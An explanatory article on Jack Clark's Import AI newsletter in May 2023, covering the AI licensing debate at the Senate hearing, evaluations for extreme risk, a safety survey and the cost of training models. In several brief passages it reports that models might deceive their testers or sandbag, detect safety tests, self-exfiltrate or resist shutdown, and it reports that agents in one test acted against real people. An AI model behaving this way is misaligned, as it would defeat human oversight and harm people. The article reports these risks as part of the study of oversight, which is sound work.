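# Import AI in May 2023: Jack Clark's newsletter in the month of the Senate AI hearing and the extinction statement

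## The newsletter, the White House meeting and the Senate hearing

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence. He summarises research papers, company announcements and government policy and says why he thinks each matters. In May 2023 he published five issues, numbered 327 to 331.

By May 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had been on the market for about six months, and its successor model GPT-4 for less than two. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should require companies to get a licence to develop or release AI models above a set level of capability. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which concerns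 human extinction.

### Clark and the form of Import AI

According to the newsletter's Substack page, Clark reported on distributed systems (many computers working as one) for the technology site The Register, then on neural networks for Bloomberg, before becoming policy director of OpenAI. He says the newsletter is meant to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to many people, because he believes that closing gaps in information helps keep societies stable.

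He was also an interested party. Anthropic builds large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the four company heads at the White House. A licensing rule for the most capable models would have applied to firms like Anthropic. It might also have protected them from smaller competitors, as critics of licensing soon pointed out. Clark did not hide the connection. In *Import AI 331*, for instance, he tells readers that he co-wrote a paper he is summarising, on testing AI models for extreme risks.

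Each issue from that May has four to six items and ends with a very short piece of science fiction. A brief item in *Import AI 327* shows the pattern the items follow. Clark's headline is that Republicans have attacked President Biden with an "AI-generated future history". In a one-line teaser below it, he predicts that 2024 will be the year of the "AI-first election". He then reports in two sentences, drawing on the news site Axios, that the Republican National Committee had made a video of a dystopian future under a re-elected Biden, and that a spokesperson called it the committee's first video made entirely with AI.

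Under the heading "Why this matters", Clark describes the video as an example of "Reality Collapse", his term from an earlier issue for a culture where people curate their own captivating realities for entertainment or politics. He predicts that AI-made visions of the future will compete for voters in 2024, and that many of those voters may not realise they are looking at imaginary things. The item ends with a link to the Axios story. Clark gives his interpretation about as much room as the news, and he offers no evidence for the forecast beyond the one video. This is fairly typical of the shorter items. Those on research papers include more technical detail, often with the researchers' own figures.

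Issue 327 ends with "New Religion+", a story about superintelligent AI systems that fear some rival will learn to break their minds. They discover that religious belief can change an AI system's goals, so they send "belief bombs" across the galaxy to make other civilisations turn inward and never expand far enough to threaten them. Clark usually adds a list of the ideas behind each story.

### The calendar for May 2023

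Clark's issues of *Import AI* came out on Mondays. Issue 328 appeared four days after the White House meeting, issue 329 the day before the Senate hearing, and issue 330 six days after it. Issue 331 came out the day before the extinction statement.

| Date (2023) | Import AI | Public event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Issue 327: image generation on phones; hackers using GPT-4; a £100 million AI taskforce in the UK | |
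| 4 May | | Harris meets four AI company heads at the White House |
| 8 May | Issue 328: cheaper training of image models; the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | |
| 15 May | Issue 329: a proposal to avoid building AI agents; a call for precaution from medical researchers | |
| 16 May | | Altman, Montgomery and Marcus testify to a Senate subcommittee |
| 22 May | Issue 330: Palantir's military AI platform; a survey on safety practices at AI companies | |
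| 29 May | Issue 331: modifying large models on a single chip; testing for extreme risks | |
| 30 May | | The Center for AI Safety releases the Statement on AI Risk |

Clark reported neither the meeting nor the hearing in the issues archived on his website, and no reason for the omission is on record. He covered the British taskforce in issue 327 and a survey on regulating AI companies in issue 330, so he was not leaving out government policy as a rule. In the week after the hearing, he came closest to its subject in issue 330, where he wrote in an item about the startup Together that "many AI companies are advocating for the centralization of AI development" around a few actors. He named none of those companies and did not mention Congress.

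### The White House meeting of 4 May

The White House (2023) listed those present. Besides Altman and Amodei, the company heads were Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet. Nine officials and advisers joined Harris, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. President Biden dropped in. The press did not attend. According to the official summary, participants discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate and verify that the systems were safe, and how to secure them against attackers.

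The administration announced three measures that morning, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023):

- The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new National AI Research Institutes, which would bring the total to 25.
- Seven developers (Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI) had agreed to put their models up for public evaluation in August at DEF CON 31, a large hacker convention, on a platform built by the company Scale AI.
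- The Office of Management and Budget would publish draft rules that summer on how federal agencies should buy and use AI, and would invite public comment.

The DEF CON event was the newest of these. On a press call the evening before, a senior official said the idea came from cybersecurity (White House, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023). Security teams have long used red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults before others do. At DEF CON, thousands of people would do this to chatbots, and the organisers would report any faults to the companies to fix. The official called it the first public assessment of several large language models. When a reporter asked whether testing would continue as companies released new products or whether this was a single snapshot, the official answered only that it was "an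 important first step".

None of the three measures obliged an AI company to do anything. The developers had volunteered for DEF CON, and the forthcoming rules would bind federal agencies. Another reporter on the call asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. The official replied that the companies had an important responsibility and that the meeting was partly to discuss how they would fulfil their pledges. Harris (2023) went a little further in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, saying that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products and that the administration might advance new regulations and support new legislation.

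### The Senate hearing of 16 May

The hearing twelve days later, before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, was about legislation. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a speech that sounded like him but was written by ChatGPT and voiced by software that had cloned his voice from recordings of his floor speeches.

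Three witnesses testified under oath: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods. Nobody from Anthropic appeared.

Altman had already put his main idea in writing. In his prepared statement, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", with safety standards that experts from many fields would regularly update. The fullest version came in answer to Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy asked each witness, in plain English, for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman gave three:

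1. A new agency would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards built on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", in other words make working copies of itself and get them out of its developer's computers. A model would have to pass such tests before release.
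3. Independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman said.

Marcus also wanted an agency, but on the model of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. A developer would have to make a safety case, showing outside scientists why a product's benefits outweigh its harms. A monitoring body would follow the product after release and have the power to recall it. His third request was public money for research on making AI trustworthy. He also favoured an international agency, and Altman, to some surprise, backed him.

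Montgomery proposed what IBM calls precision regulation, in which the law would govern particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Congress would define which uses are high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and assess the effects of high-risk systems, including bias. She compared this to the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation. She would rely first on existing regulators to enforce the rules.

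The three proposals differ most in what would trigger regulation. Altman's licence would depend on what a model can do, and would cover development as well as release. Marcus focused on how many people a system would reach. He thought a company might reasonably offer a new system to a million or ten million people, but should not offer it to a hundred million without outside review. Montgomery's rules would apply when somebody put AI to a risky use, such as deciding whom to hire. A model able to copy itself out of a laboratory would therefore concern Altman's agency before it had any customers, whereas Montgomery's rules would largely not apply until someone put it to a risky use. An advantage of her approach is that regulators and courts were already familiar with the harms it addresses, such as discrimination in lending.

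### How the senators responded

Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, called the occasion historic and said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Senators repeatedly said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Several worried about elections. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place and getting one that directed voters to an address that did not exist.

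Senators from both parties supported the idea of an agency. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and he wanted a body that could put an offender out of business. He pressed Montgomery hard when she said she did not think a new agency was necessary. She conceded that some AI tools might need a licence, and later, under gentler questioning from the Democrat Cory Booker, that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and "absolutely" had to create an agency.

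Others doubted that an agency would work. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and proposed a federal law giving anyone harmed by generative AI the right to sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Altman thought people could sue already, though he welcomed clearer laws. Blumenthal, who had spent twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general, left the agency question open. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

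Hawley also raised the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus, who had signed it, said that he had meant it "spiritually, not literally", and that there should be no mass release without a safety case. Altman objected to a fixed pause because everyone would face the same question when it ended. He preferred standards that a model must meet. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Booker thought nobody would pause because no one had the power to make them.

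### Objections to licensing

Altman's proposal drew criticism within days. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a detailed response in the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that licensing was premature because AI was changing so fast that it was hard to predict what problems it would cause, and harder still to know which policies would help. The article also questioned the lesson from social media, because Congress could hardly have foreseen the harms ten or twenty years earlier. It recommended waiting a year or two, and in the meantime funding research and setting up an agency to investigate weaknesses in computer security.

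Altman had partly answered this at the hearing. When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, he agreed that the models available then did not need one. He wanted licences for the models he expected later, as companies approached artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most tasks. This makes the proposal more modest, but it also partly supports the critics, since the rules would cover capabilities that nobody had yet seen.

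A second difficulty was defining what the law would cover. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told Understanding AI that she was "a little perplexed" by the plan, which did not fit existing laws. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia had asked Altman directly for a definition. Altman said the easiest line to draw was the amount of computing power used in training, with a threshold that could change as methods became more efficient. He preferred a line based on capabilities, which he thought more accurate but harder to write down. Pressed for examples, he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. The first is a much vaguer thing to test for than the second, since advertising and ordinary argument also change what people believe.

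The Understanding AI article also gave two reasons why testing might not be enough. A system dangerous enough to worry about might be good at deception, and could pass a test by pretending to be weaker and more harmless than it was. A safe model might also become part of an unsafe system, as when hobbyists connected language models to programs that let the models make and carry out plans. Marcus partly addressed the second problem. He brought up one such program, Auto-GPT, and argued that an outside agency should demand reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released a product of that kind. No witness discussed whether a model might deceive its testers. Some testing had begun, however. Altman wrote that before releasing GPT-4, his company had let the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, make a preliminary check of the model's ability to act on its own.

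The most persistent objection to Altman's proposal is that licensing favours incumbents, because a startup may not be able to afford the lawyers, audits and months of testing that a large company can. The Understanding AI article warned that a licensing regime could cement the dominance of Google and OpenAI. Marcus had made much the same point at the hearing, where he listed regulatory capture among the dangers of an agency, meaning rules that look strict, change little, and keep small companies out. Altman accepted the danger and said his threshold was the answer. He told Welch that the pressure "should be on us" and on Google, while startups, independent researchers and developers of open models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) should face lighter rules.

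Whether that answer is good enough depends on where the threshold sits and who moves it. Small developers gain if it stays well above what they can build. But Altman had conceded that it might have to be lowered as training became more efficient, and it would then cover more of them. He also told Booker that only a few companies could train the most advanced models anyway, because of the cost, and that a small number would be easier to watch.

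Some weeks later, Marcus returned to the subject more anxiously in *Two models of AI oversight*. He had sat three feet from Altman and thought him at least partly sincere, but he didn't think Altman's sincerity mattered, because Microsoft, as he understood it, could use OpenAI's models as it pleased, and government rules were what counted. The White House meeting had troubled him because scientists had little part in it. He asked for an approval process for any AI deployed at large scale, with independent audits after release.

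### Altman's testimony in 2025

Two years later Altman no longer supported government approval before release, which was the core of what he had asked for in 2023. On 8 May 2025 he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", with executives from Microsoft and the chip and computing companies AMD and CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, reports that he repeatedly rejected specific calls for regulation and said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". He was answering a loaded question about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval, and he also said that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

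Altman's answer about a much milder idea is consistent with this. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to support the development of AI standards. The other three said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it," and added, "It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

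Fortune (2025) called Altman's 2025 testimony "worlds away from his 2023 appearance". By then Donald Trump had replaced Biden as president and was removing what he saw as barriers to innovation, and the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, was promising a bill to reduce regulation. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces a comparison of the two appearances by the commentator Peter Wildeford, along with a guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Fear of losing ground to China ran through the 2025 hearing, but Altman had already raised it in 2023. When Welch asked him then what might go wrong with an AI agency, the first danger he named was that it would slow American industry while "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

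## What Import AI said about testing and government regulation

Taken together, Clark's comments on other people's work in the May 2023 issues amount to an argument that someone has to measure what models can do, developers have to act on the results, and governments have to require what companies will not do alone. He never set out a programme for overseeing AI in those issues. The comments appeared across four issues, and the one on measurement came last, on 29 May.

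### Measuring what a model can do

In issue 331 Clark summarised *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). He was one of its 21 authors, most of them from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. The paper did "state the obvious", he wrote, but readers would be surprised how immature the field was. It dealt with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable political disruption, such as a war between states. It proposed that developers ask two questions about a model.

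The first question is whether the model is capable of such harm. Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to answer this. The paper lists nine capabilities to look for, including mounting cyberattacks, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and self-replication, which was Altman's example at the hearing. The second question is whether the model would tend to use its capabilities harmfully. Tests for this, called alignment evaluations, look for signs that a model pursues goals nobody gave it, seeks power, or resists being shut down.

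Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or its goals went wrong. A model able to shut down a power grid would count as dangerous even if it had refused every request to do so. Under this proposal, its developer could release it only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it would behave as intended.

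The developer then uses the answers to decide how to train and release the model. Before a large training run, it tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It repeats the tests at intervals during training. If the results are bad enough, it delays or pauses the run, changes the training method, or settles for a weaker model. Before release, it uses the results to decide whether to go ahead and with what restrictions. It releases the model to a few users first and keeps testing after release, because people find new uses for the model and the developer keeps updating it.

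The company's own staff would do some of this testing, and outside researchers and independent auditors would do the rest. Shevlane and colleagues wanted policymakers to require outside audits of highly capable models. In a mature system, they wrote, a developer might also need approval from an auditor or regulator before a risky training run, which is close to the licence Altman had described to the Senate. Clark left both points out of his summary. He made the more basic point that "you can't manage what you can't measure", and wrote that "the harder next step will be building the evaluations themselves".

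Few tests for dangerous abilities existed at the time. Besides checking GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center had tested Anthropic's Claude for the ability to spread by itself. Google DeepMind had a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The game tests something much narrower than the ability to manipulate a whole electorate.

Alignment evaluations looked even harder. A model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Like Altman's critics, Shevlane and colleagues worried that a model might deceive its testers. They also worried that developers would train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests.

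Researchers have since built many of the missing tests. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes dangerous-capability evaluations as central to the study of catastrophic risk and cites research in which 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. Models recognising tests has also become a real problem. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This affects alignment evaluations most, since good behaviour in a recognised test may not carry over to ordinary use. Capability tests are less affected when the model succeeds, because a model that writes a working cyberattack has shown it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not have tried.

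### What companies should do

A week earlier, in issue 330, Clark had covered a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

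Clark reported that 98% of respondents agreed with five practices: risk assessments before release, dangerous-capability evaluations, outside audits of models, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming. The figure is correct, but monitoring how people use a system and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it also reached 98%. With 51 respondents, 98% is all but one. Clark gave a "giant caveat" about the small sample but thought the results worth reporting because the companies themselves were small.

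The sample has another weakness, which he did not mention. Seven of the respondents who agreed to be named also co-wrote the extreme-risks paper, and two more of that paper's co-authors helped write the survey, so the two documents are not independent evidence of what experts thought. Schuett and colleagues also suspected that their general wording had raised agreement. It is easier to favour "outside audits" than a particular audit with a named auditor and a date. Two later reviewers raised similar concerns about the sample and about the gap between agreeing with a practice in principle and carrying it out, according to the *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*.

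Clark listed the least popular practices as notifying other companies before releasing a model, letting their researchers examine it, avoiding sudden jumps in capability, and notifying people the model would harm. He inferred that "governments have a role here" because companies could carry out the popular practices on their own, while the unpopular ones would either violate antitrust law (which limits cooperation between competitors) or require regulation and larger bureaucracies.

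The survey's own scores do not fit this division very well:

| Practice | Average score | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before release | 1.8 | Independent auditors |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | 1.7 | Governments and other AI companies |
| Sharing information about security threats | 1.5 | Other AI companies |
| Notifying a government before release | 0.9 | Governments |
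| Notifying people the model would harm | 0.9 | Those people |
| Letting other companies' researchers examine a model | 0.7 | Other AI companies |
| Avoiding jumps in capability | 0.6 | Nobody |
| Notifying other companies before release | 0.4 | Other AI companies |

Reporting accidents was among the most popular ideas, though it involves both governments and competitors. Avoiding jumps in capability, which a company could do alone, was among the least popular. Even the lowest-scoring practices had mild support, with averages above zero. Clark also omitted one of the five lowest-scoring practices, notifying a government before release, which is the most relevant to his conclusion. Company staff gave it 0.5 and academics 1.5, but with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant.

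Nobody asked respondents for their reasons. At a workshop on 5 May, some invited experts named antitrust as an obstacle to cooperation, which partly supports Clark. A better reason they gave for involving governments was that a company may accept lower profits for the sake of safety only if its competitors do the same. But that applies as much to audits and red teaming as to the practices at the bottom of the list. Schuett and colleagues thought it unlikely that every company was following all 50 practices well enough, so near-universal agreement did not guarantee that companies would act. Clark's conclusion may well be right, but the survey is weak evidence for it.

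### The UK taskforce and the Turing Institute

Issue 327 gives a different reason for governments to get involved. Clark reported that the British government had created a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It had an initial £100 million and would supervise a separate £900 million for computing power. The taskforce was not a regulator. It was meant to promote British AI and make the country a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Clark wrote that "AI is power and power is sovereignty", and he saw the taskforce as an attempt by a Western government to gain some influence over a technology that private companies mostly controlled.

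That is an argument for governments to have their own computers and expertise. It also supports the case for regulation, because a government that cannot test a model will struggle to enforce a rule about what models may do. The taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research body within the science department that tests advanced models before companies release them.

AISI has encountered one of the hazards that Clark and his co-authors warned of in 2023, that a badly run test could itself cause harm. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people, well beyond their task, during a test of their hacking ability. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet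 access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

Overseeing deployed agents is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's testing, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

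In issue 329 Clark discussed an attack by the entrepreneur Martin Goodson on the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, for largely ignoring the rise of large language models. Goodson wanted technology companies at the centre of the new taskforce, and a panel of technical specialists to advise the government, with no investors, "thought-leaders" or philosophers unless they had technical skills. Clark, who mentioned that he had friends at the institute, agreed with some of this. He thought bodies like the Turing preferred consultations and reports to building anything, and that people find it easier to think clearly about a technology if they build it or work alongside those who do.

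This argument has some merit. Shevlane and colleagues similarly wrote that nothing can replace a developer's own evaluations, because its staff know how the model was designed and have fuller access to it. AISI runs its own tests, so it is much closer to what Clark wanted than a body that mostly holds meetings would be.

But the people who know a technology best are often the people who profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He grants that Amodei is right about the dangers of a commercial race, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. An engineer may be the best person to estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but that gives the engineer no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Goodson's panel would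 have left out many of the people who study that second question. Clark's version is milder, since it allows for people who work alongside builders, as he did.

### Bengio's AI scientists

The same issue covered a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also co-wrote the extreme-risks paper, to build "AI scientists" instead of AI agents. *AI Scientists* starts from the worry that a system with a goal may form subgoals its makers never intended. An agent told to cure cancer might learn to avoid being switched off, because it cannot cure anything once it is off. An AI scientist would read the available evidence and propose theories to explain it, but it would have no goals and take no actions.

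The method is Bayesian inference, which gives each possible theory a probability according to how simple it is and how well it fits the data. A second neural network, trained on the theories from the first, would answer questions by averaging over them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose there is a 98% probability that a theory implying an action is harmless is correct, and a 2% probability that the correct theory is one implying the action would certainly cause a disaster. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would treat the action as safe. If it instead weighted both theories by their probability, it would calculate a 2% chance of disaster and reject the action if people had set the limit at one in a thousand. Bengio describes this kind of check in the version of his post now online, as a way to make agents safer where people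 really need them.

The distinction between scientist and agent is less clear than it sounds. Bengio himself calls the question-answering network an "AI Agent", because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then carry out the answer. The Center for AI Safety agreed in its *AI Safety Newsletter #6*, published on the day of the Senate hearing, that tools are probably safer than agents in principle, but noted that people could still use them to make propaganda or weapons.

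Bengio wanted a ban on powerful autonomous AI systems "unless proven safe". Clark liked the idea but objected that nobody could enforce it. He argued that people already knew they could build agents, which would probably be useful for making money and winning wars, and that stopping people from building them would take far closer coordination between countries than existed. Bengio also doubted that the current world order was suited to the coordination a ban would need, but he took comfort in thinking that rules against AI's nearer-term harms would be a good first step. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the obstacle was a reason to set the idea aside.

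Clark was right that people would build agents. Companies now deploy them widely for long, multi-step tasks, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. Bengio has kept working on the alternative, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing it under the name Scientist AI.

### The call for precaution

Issue 329 also covered a paper in BMJ Global Health by researchers and activists from medicine, public health and the movement against nuclear weapons. As Clark summarised it, they saw AI as a threat to democracy and privacy, to peace, and to people's livelihoods, since unemployment damages health. They wanted health professionals to campaign for safe AI on the basis of the precautionary principle, the rule that those who introduce a possibly dangerous technology should address the danger before it is proved. They were also concerned about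 the companies and other actors driving development "too quickly or too recklessly".

Clark added no "Why this matters" paragraph to this item, so it is hard to tell how far he agreed, though his other items lean towards measuring the danger first. When tests are missing or unreliable, as they were in 2023, a company that waits for evidence will carry on, while one that follows the precautionary principle will hold back. The extreme-risks paper falls between these two approaches. It calls for evidence of what a model can do, but then advises the developer to assume the worst about how that ability will be used.

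### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Anthropic has since moved towards compulsory outside testing. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) made a general case for it. By June 2026 Amodei thought that laws requiring companies to be open about their safety work were no longer enough. He called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research), with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He compared this system to aircraft inspection. His proposal closely resembles what Altman asked for in 2023 and no longer wanted by 2025.

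In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Models would undergo testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.
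5. Government and industry would control the overall pace of development.

The first two turn much of the 2023 paper's advice into law, and the third would give outsiders some of the inside knowledge that Clark valued. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

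Voluntary evaluators can report a problem but cannot fine anyone. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this criticism of Amodei's first essay in September, which compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Karpf answered that bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly addresses this criticism by calling for a law, but no such federal law exists yet. AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

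## Why Import AI thought control would be hard to enforce

Clark objected that nobody could enforce Bengio's ban on powerful agents. Other items in the May issues suggest that most controls on AI would also be hard to enforce. Engineers keep making models cheaper to reproduce and easier to alter, well-funded companies want them to be open, and states and companies compete with one another. Clark never connected these points or applied them to the licences that Altman proposed to the Senate, but a licensing agency would have to deal with all of them.

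### The falling cost of training

In issue 328, Clark reported that MosaicML, a startup specialising in efficient training, had trained a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from scratch for under $50,000. By his account, the original cost about $300,000 in mid-2022, and MosaicML had cut that to $160,000 a few months later.

Clark's figure of $300,000 is doubtful. Emad Mostaque, who founded the company behind Stable Diffusion, said that training took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, worth about $600,000 at market prices, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. dblalock (2023), in a newsletter sponsored by MosaicML, also compared the $160,000 with roughly $600,000. Clark's figure would match the same number of hours at about $2 an hour instead of $4.

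Patel, Yuen and colleagues explain in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)* that the later savings came from engineering. Stable Diffusion combines three neural networks, and only one of them changes during training. The other two turn images and captions into numbers. Engineers would normally recompute these numbers each time an image was reused, but MosaicML computed them once, in advance. It also ran some steps at lower numerical precision, so that each chip could handle more images at a time. These and a few other changes made training 2.7 times as fast as in MosaicML's earlier version. The final estimate was 21,000 chip-hours, a seventh of Mostaque's figure, though the comparison is rough because MosaicML was reproducing a later version of the model.

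Clark thought policymakers should remember that once a model exists, people quickly work out how to make it smaller and cheaper to develop. This has held up well. In 2025 Sehwag and colleagues, in *Stretching Each Dollar*, described a competitive image generator that cost $1,890 to train, by their estimate 118 times less than Stable Diffusion. For language models, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. Models are also getting cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

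Suppose a law required a licence for any training run above a certain amount of computing power, set at the level needed for some dangerous capability. At Epoch AI's rate, two years later a developer could reach that capability with one thirty-sixth of that computing power and need no licence. Altman had conceded that the threshold might have to come down, and at this rate it would have to fall quickly.

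The most capable models have meanwhile become far more expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That fits Altman's remark that a regulator would have only a few leading companies to watch. Watching everyone who reached the same capability a year or two later would be much harder.

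### Fine-tuning on a single chip

Someone who can download a model doesn't need to train one from scratch. In issue 331, Clark covered a method of fine-tuning, or further training that changes how an existing model behaves, that needs little hardware. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) used it in *QLoRA* to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on one professional graphics chip with 48 GB of memory.

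Ordinary fine-tuning takes several times more memory than the model itself. The computer has to store each weight, its gradient (the correction computed from the latest examples) and a running record of past corrections. In their slides, Dettmers and colleagues put the total at 12 bytes per weight, which is 780 GB for a model with 65 billion weights.

QLoRA avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and storing each one in 4 bits, or half a byte. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the rounding is severe. But the weights of a trained network mostly cluster around zero in a bell curve, and Dettmers and colleagues spaced the 16 values to match, packing them more closely where most of the weights are. The training happens in adapters, which are small extra matrices added to each layer:

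output = XW + s·XL₁L₂

Here X is the input to the layer, W holds the layer's frozen weights, s is a fixed scale, and L₁ and L₂ are the adapters. If W measures 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million entries. Adapters measuring 4,000 by 64 and 64 by 4,000 have 512,000 entries in total, about 3% as many. The computer needs gradients and running records only for the adapter entries.

| Memory for 65 billion weights | Ordinary fine-tuning | QLoRA |
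|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 130 GB (2 bytes each) | 32.5 GB (half a byte each) |
| Gradients for them | 130 GB (2 bytes each) | None |
| Running records for them | 520 GB (8 bytes each) | None |
| Adapters, with their gradients and records | None | Roughly 10 to 13 GB |
| Total | 780 GB | Under 48 GB |

Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned more than 1,000 models to test whether the rounding reduced performance. QLoRA matched ordinary fine-tuning on models of up to 3 billion parameters. On models of 7 to 65 billion, it averaged 53.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 53.0% for adapters on unrounded weights. They did not compare it with ordinary fine-tuning at 33 or 65 billion parameters because that would have cost too much. Clark quoted the paper's claim of undiminished performance at 65 billion but did not mention this limitation.

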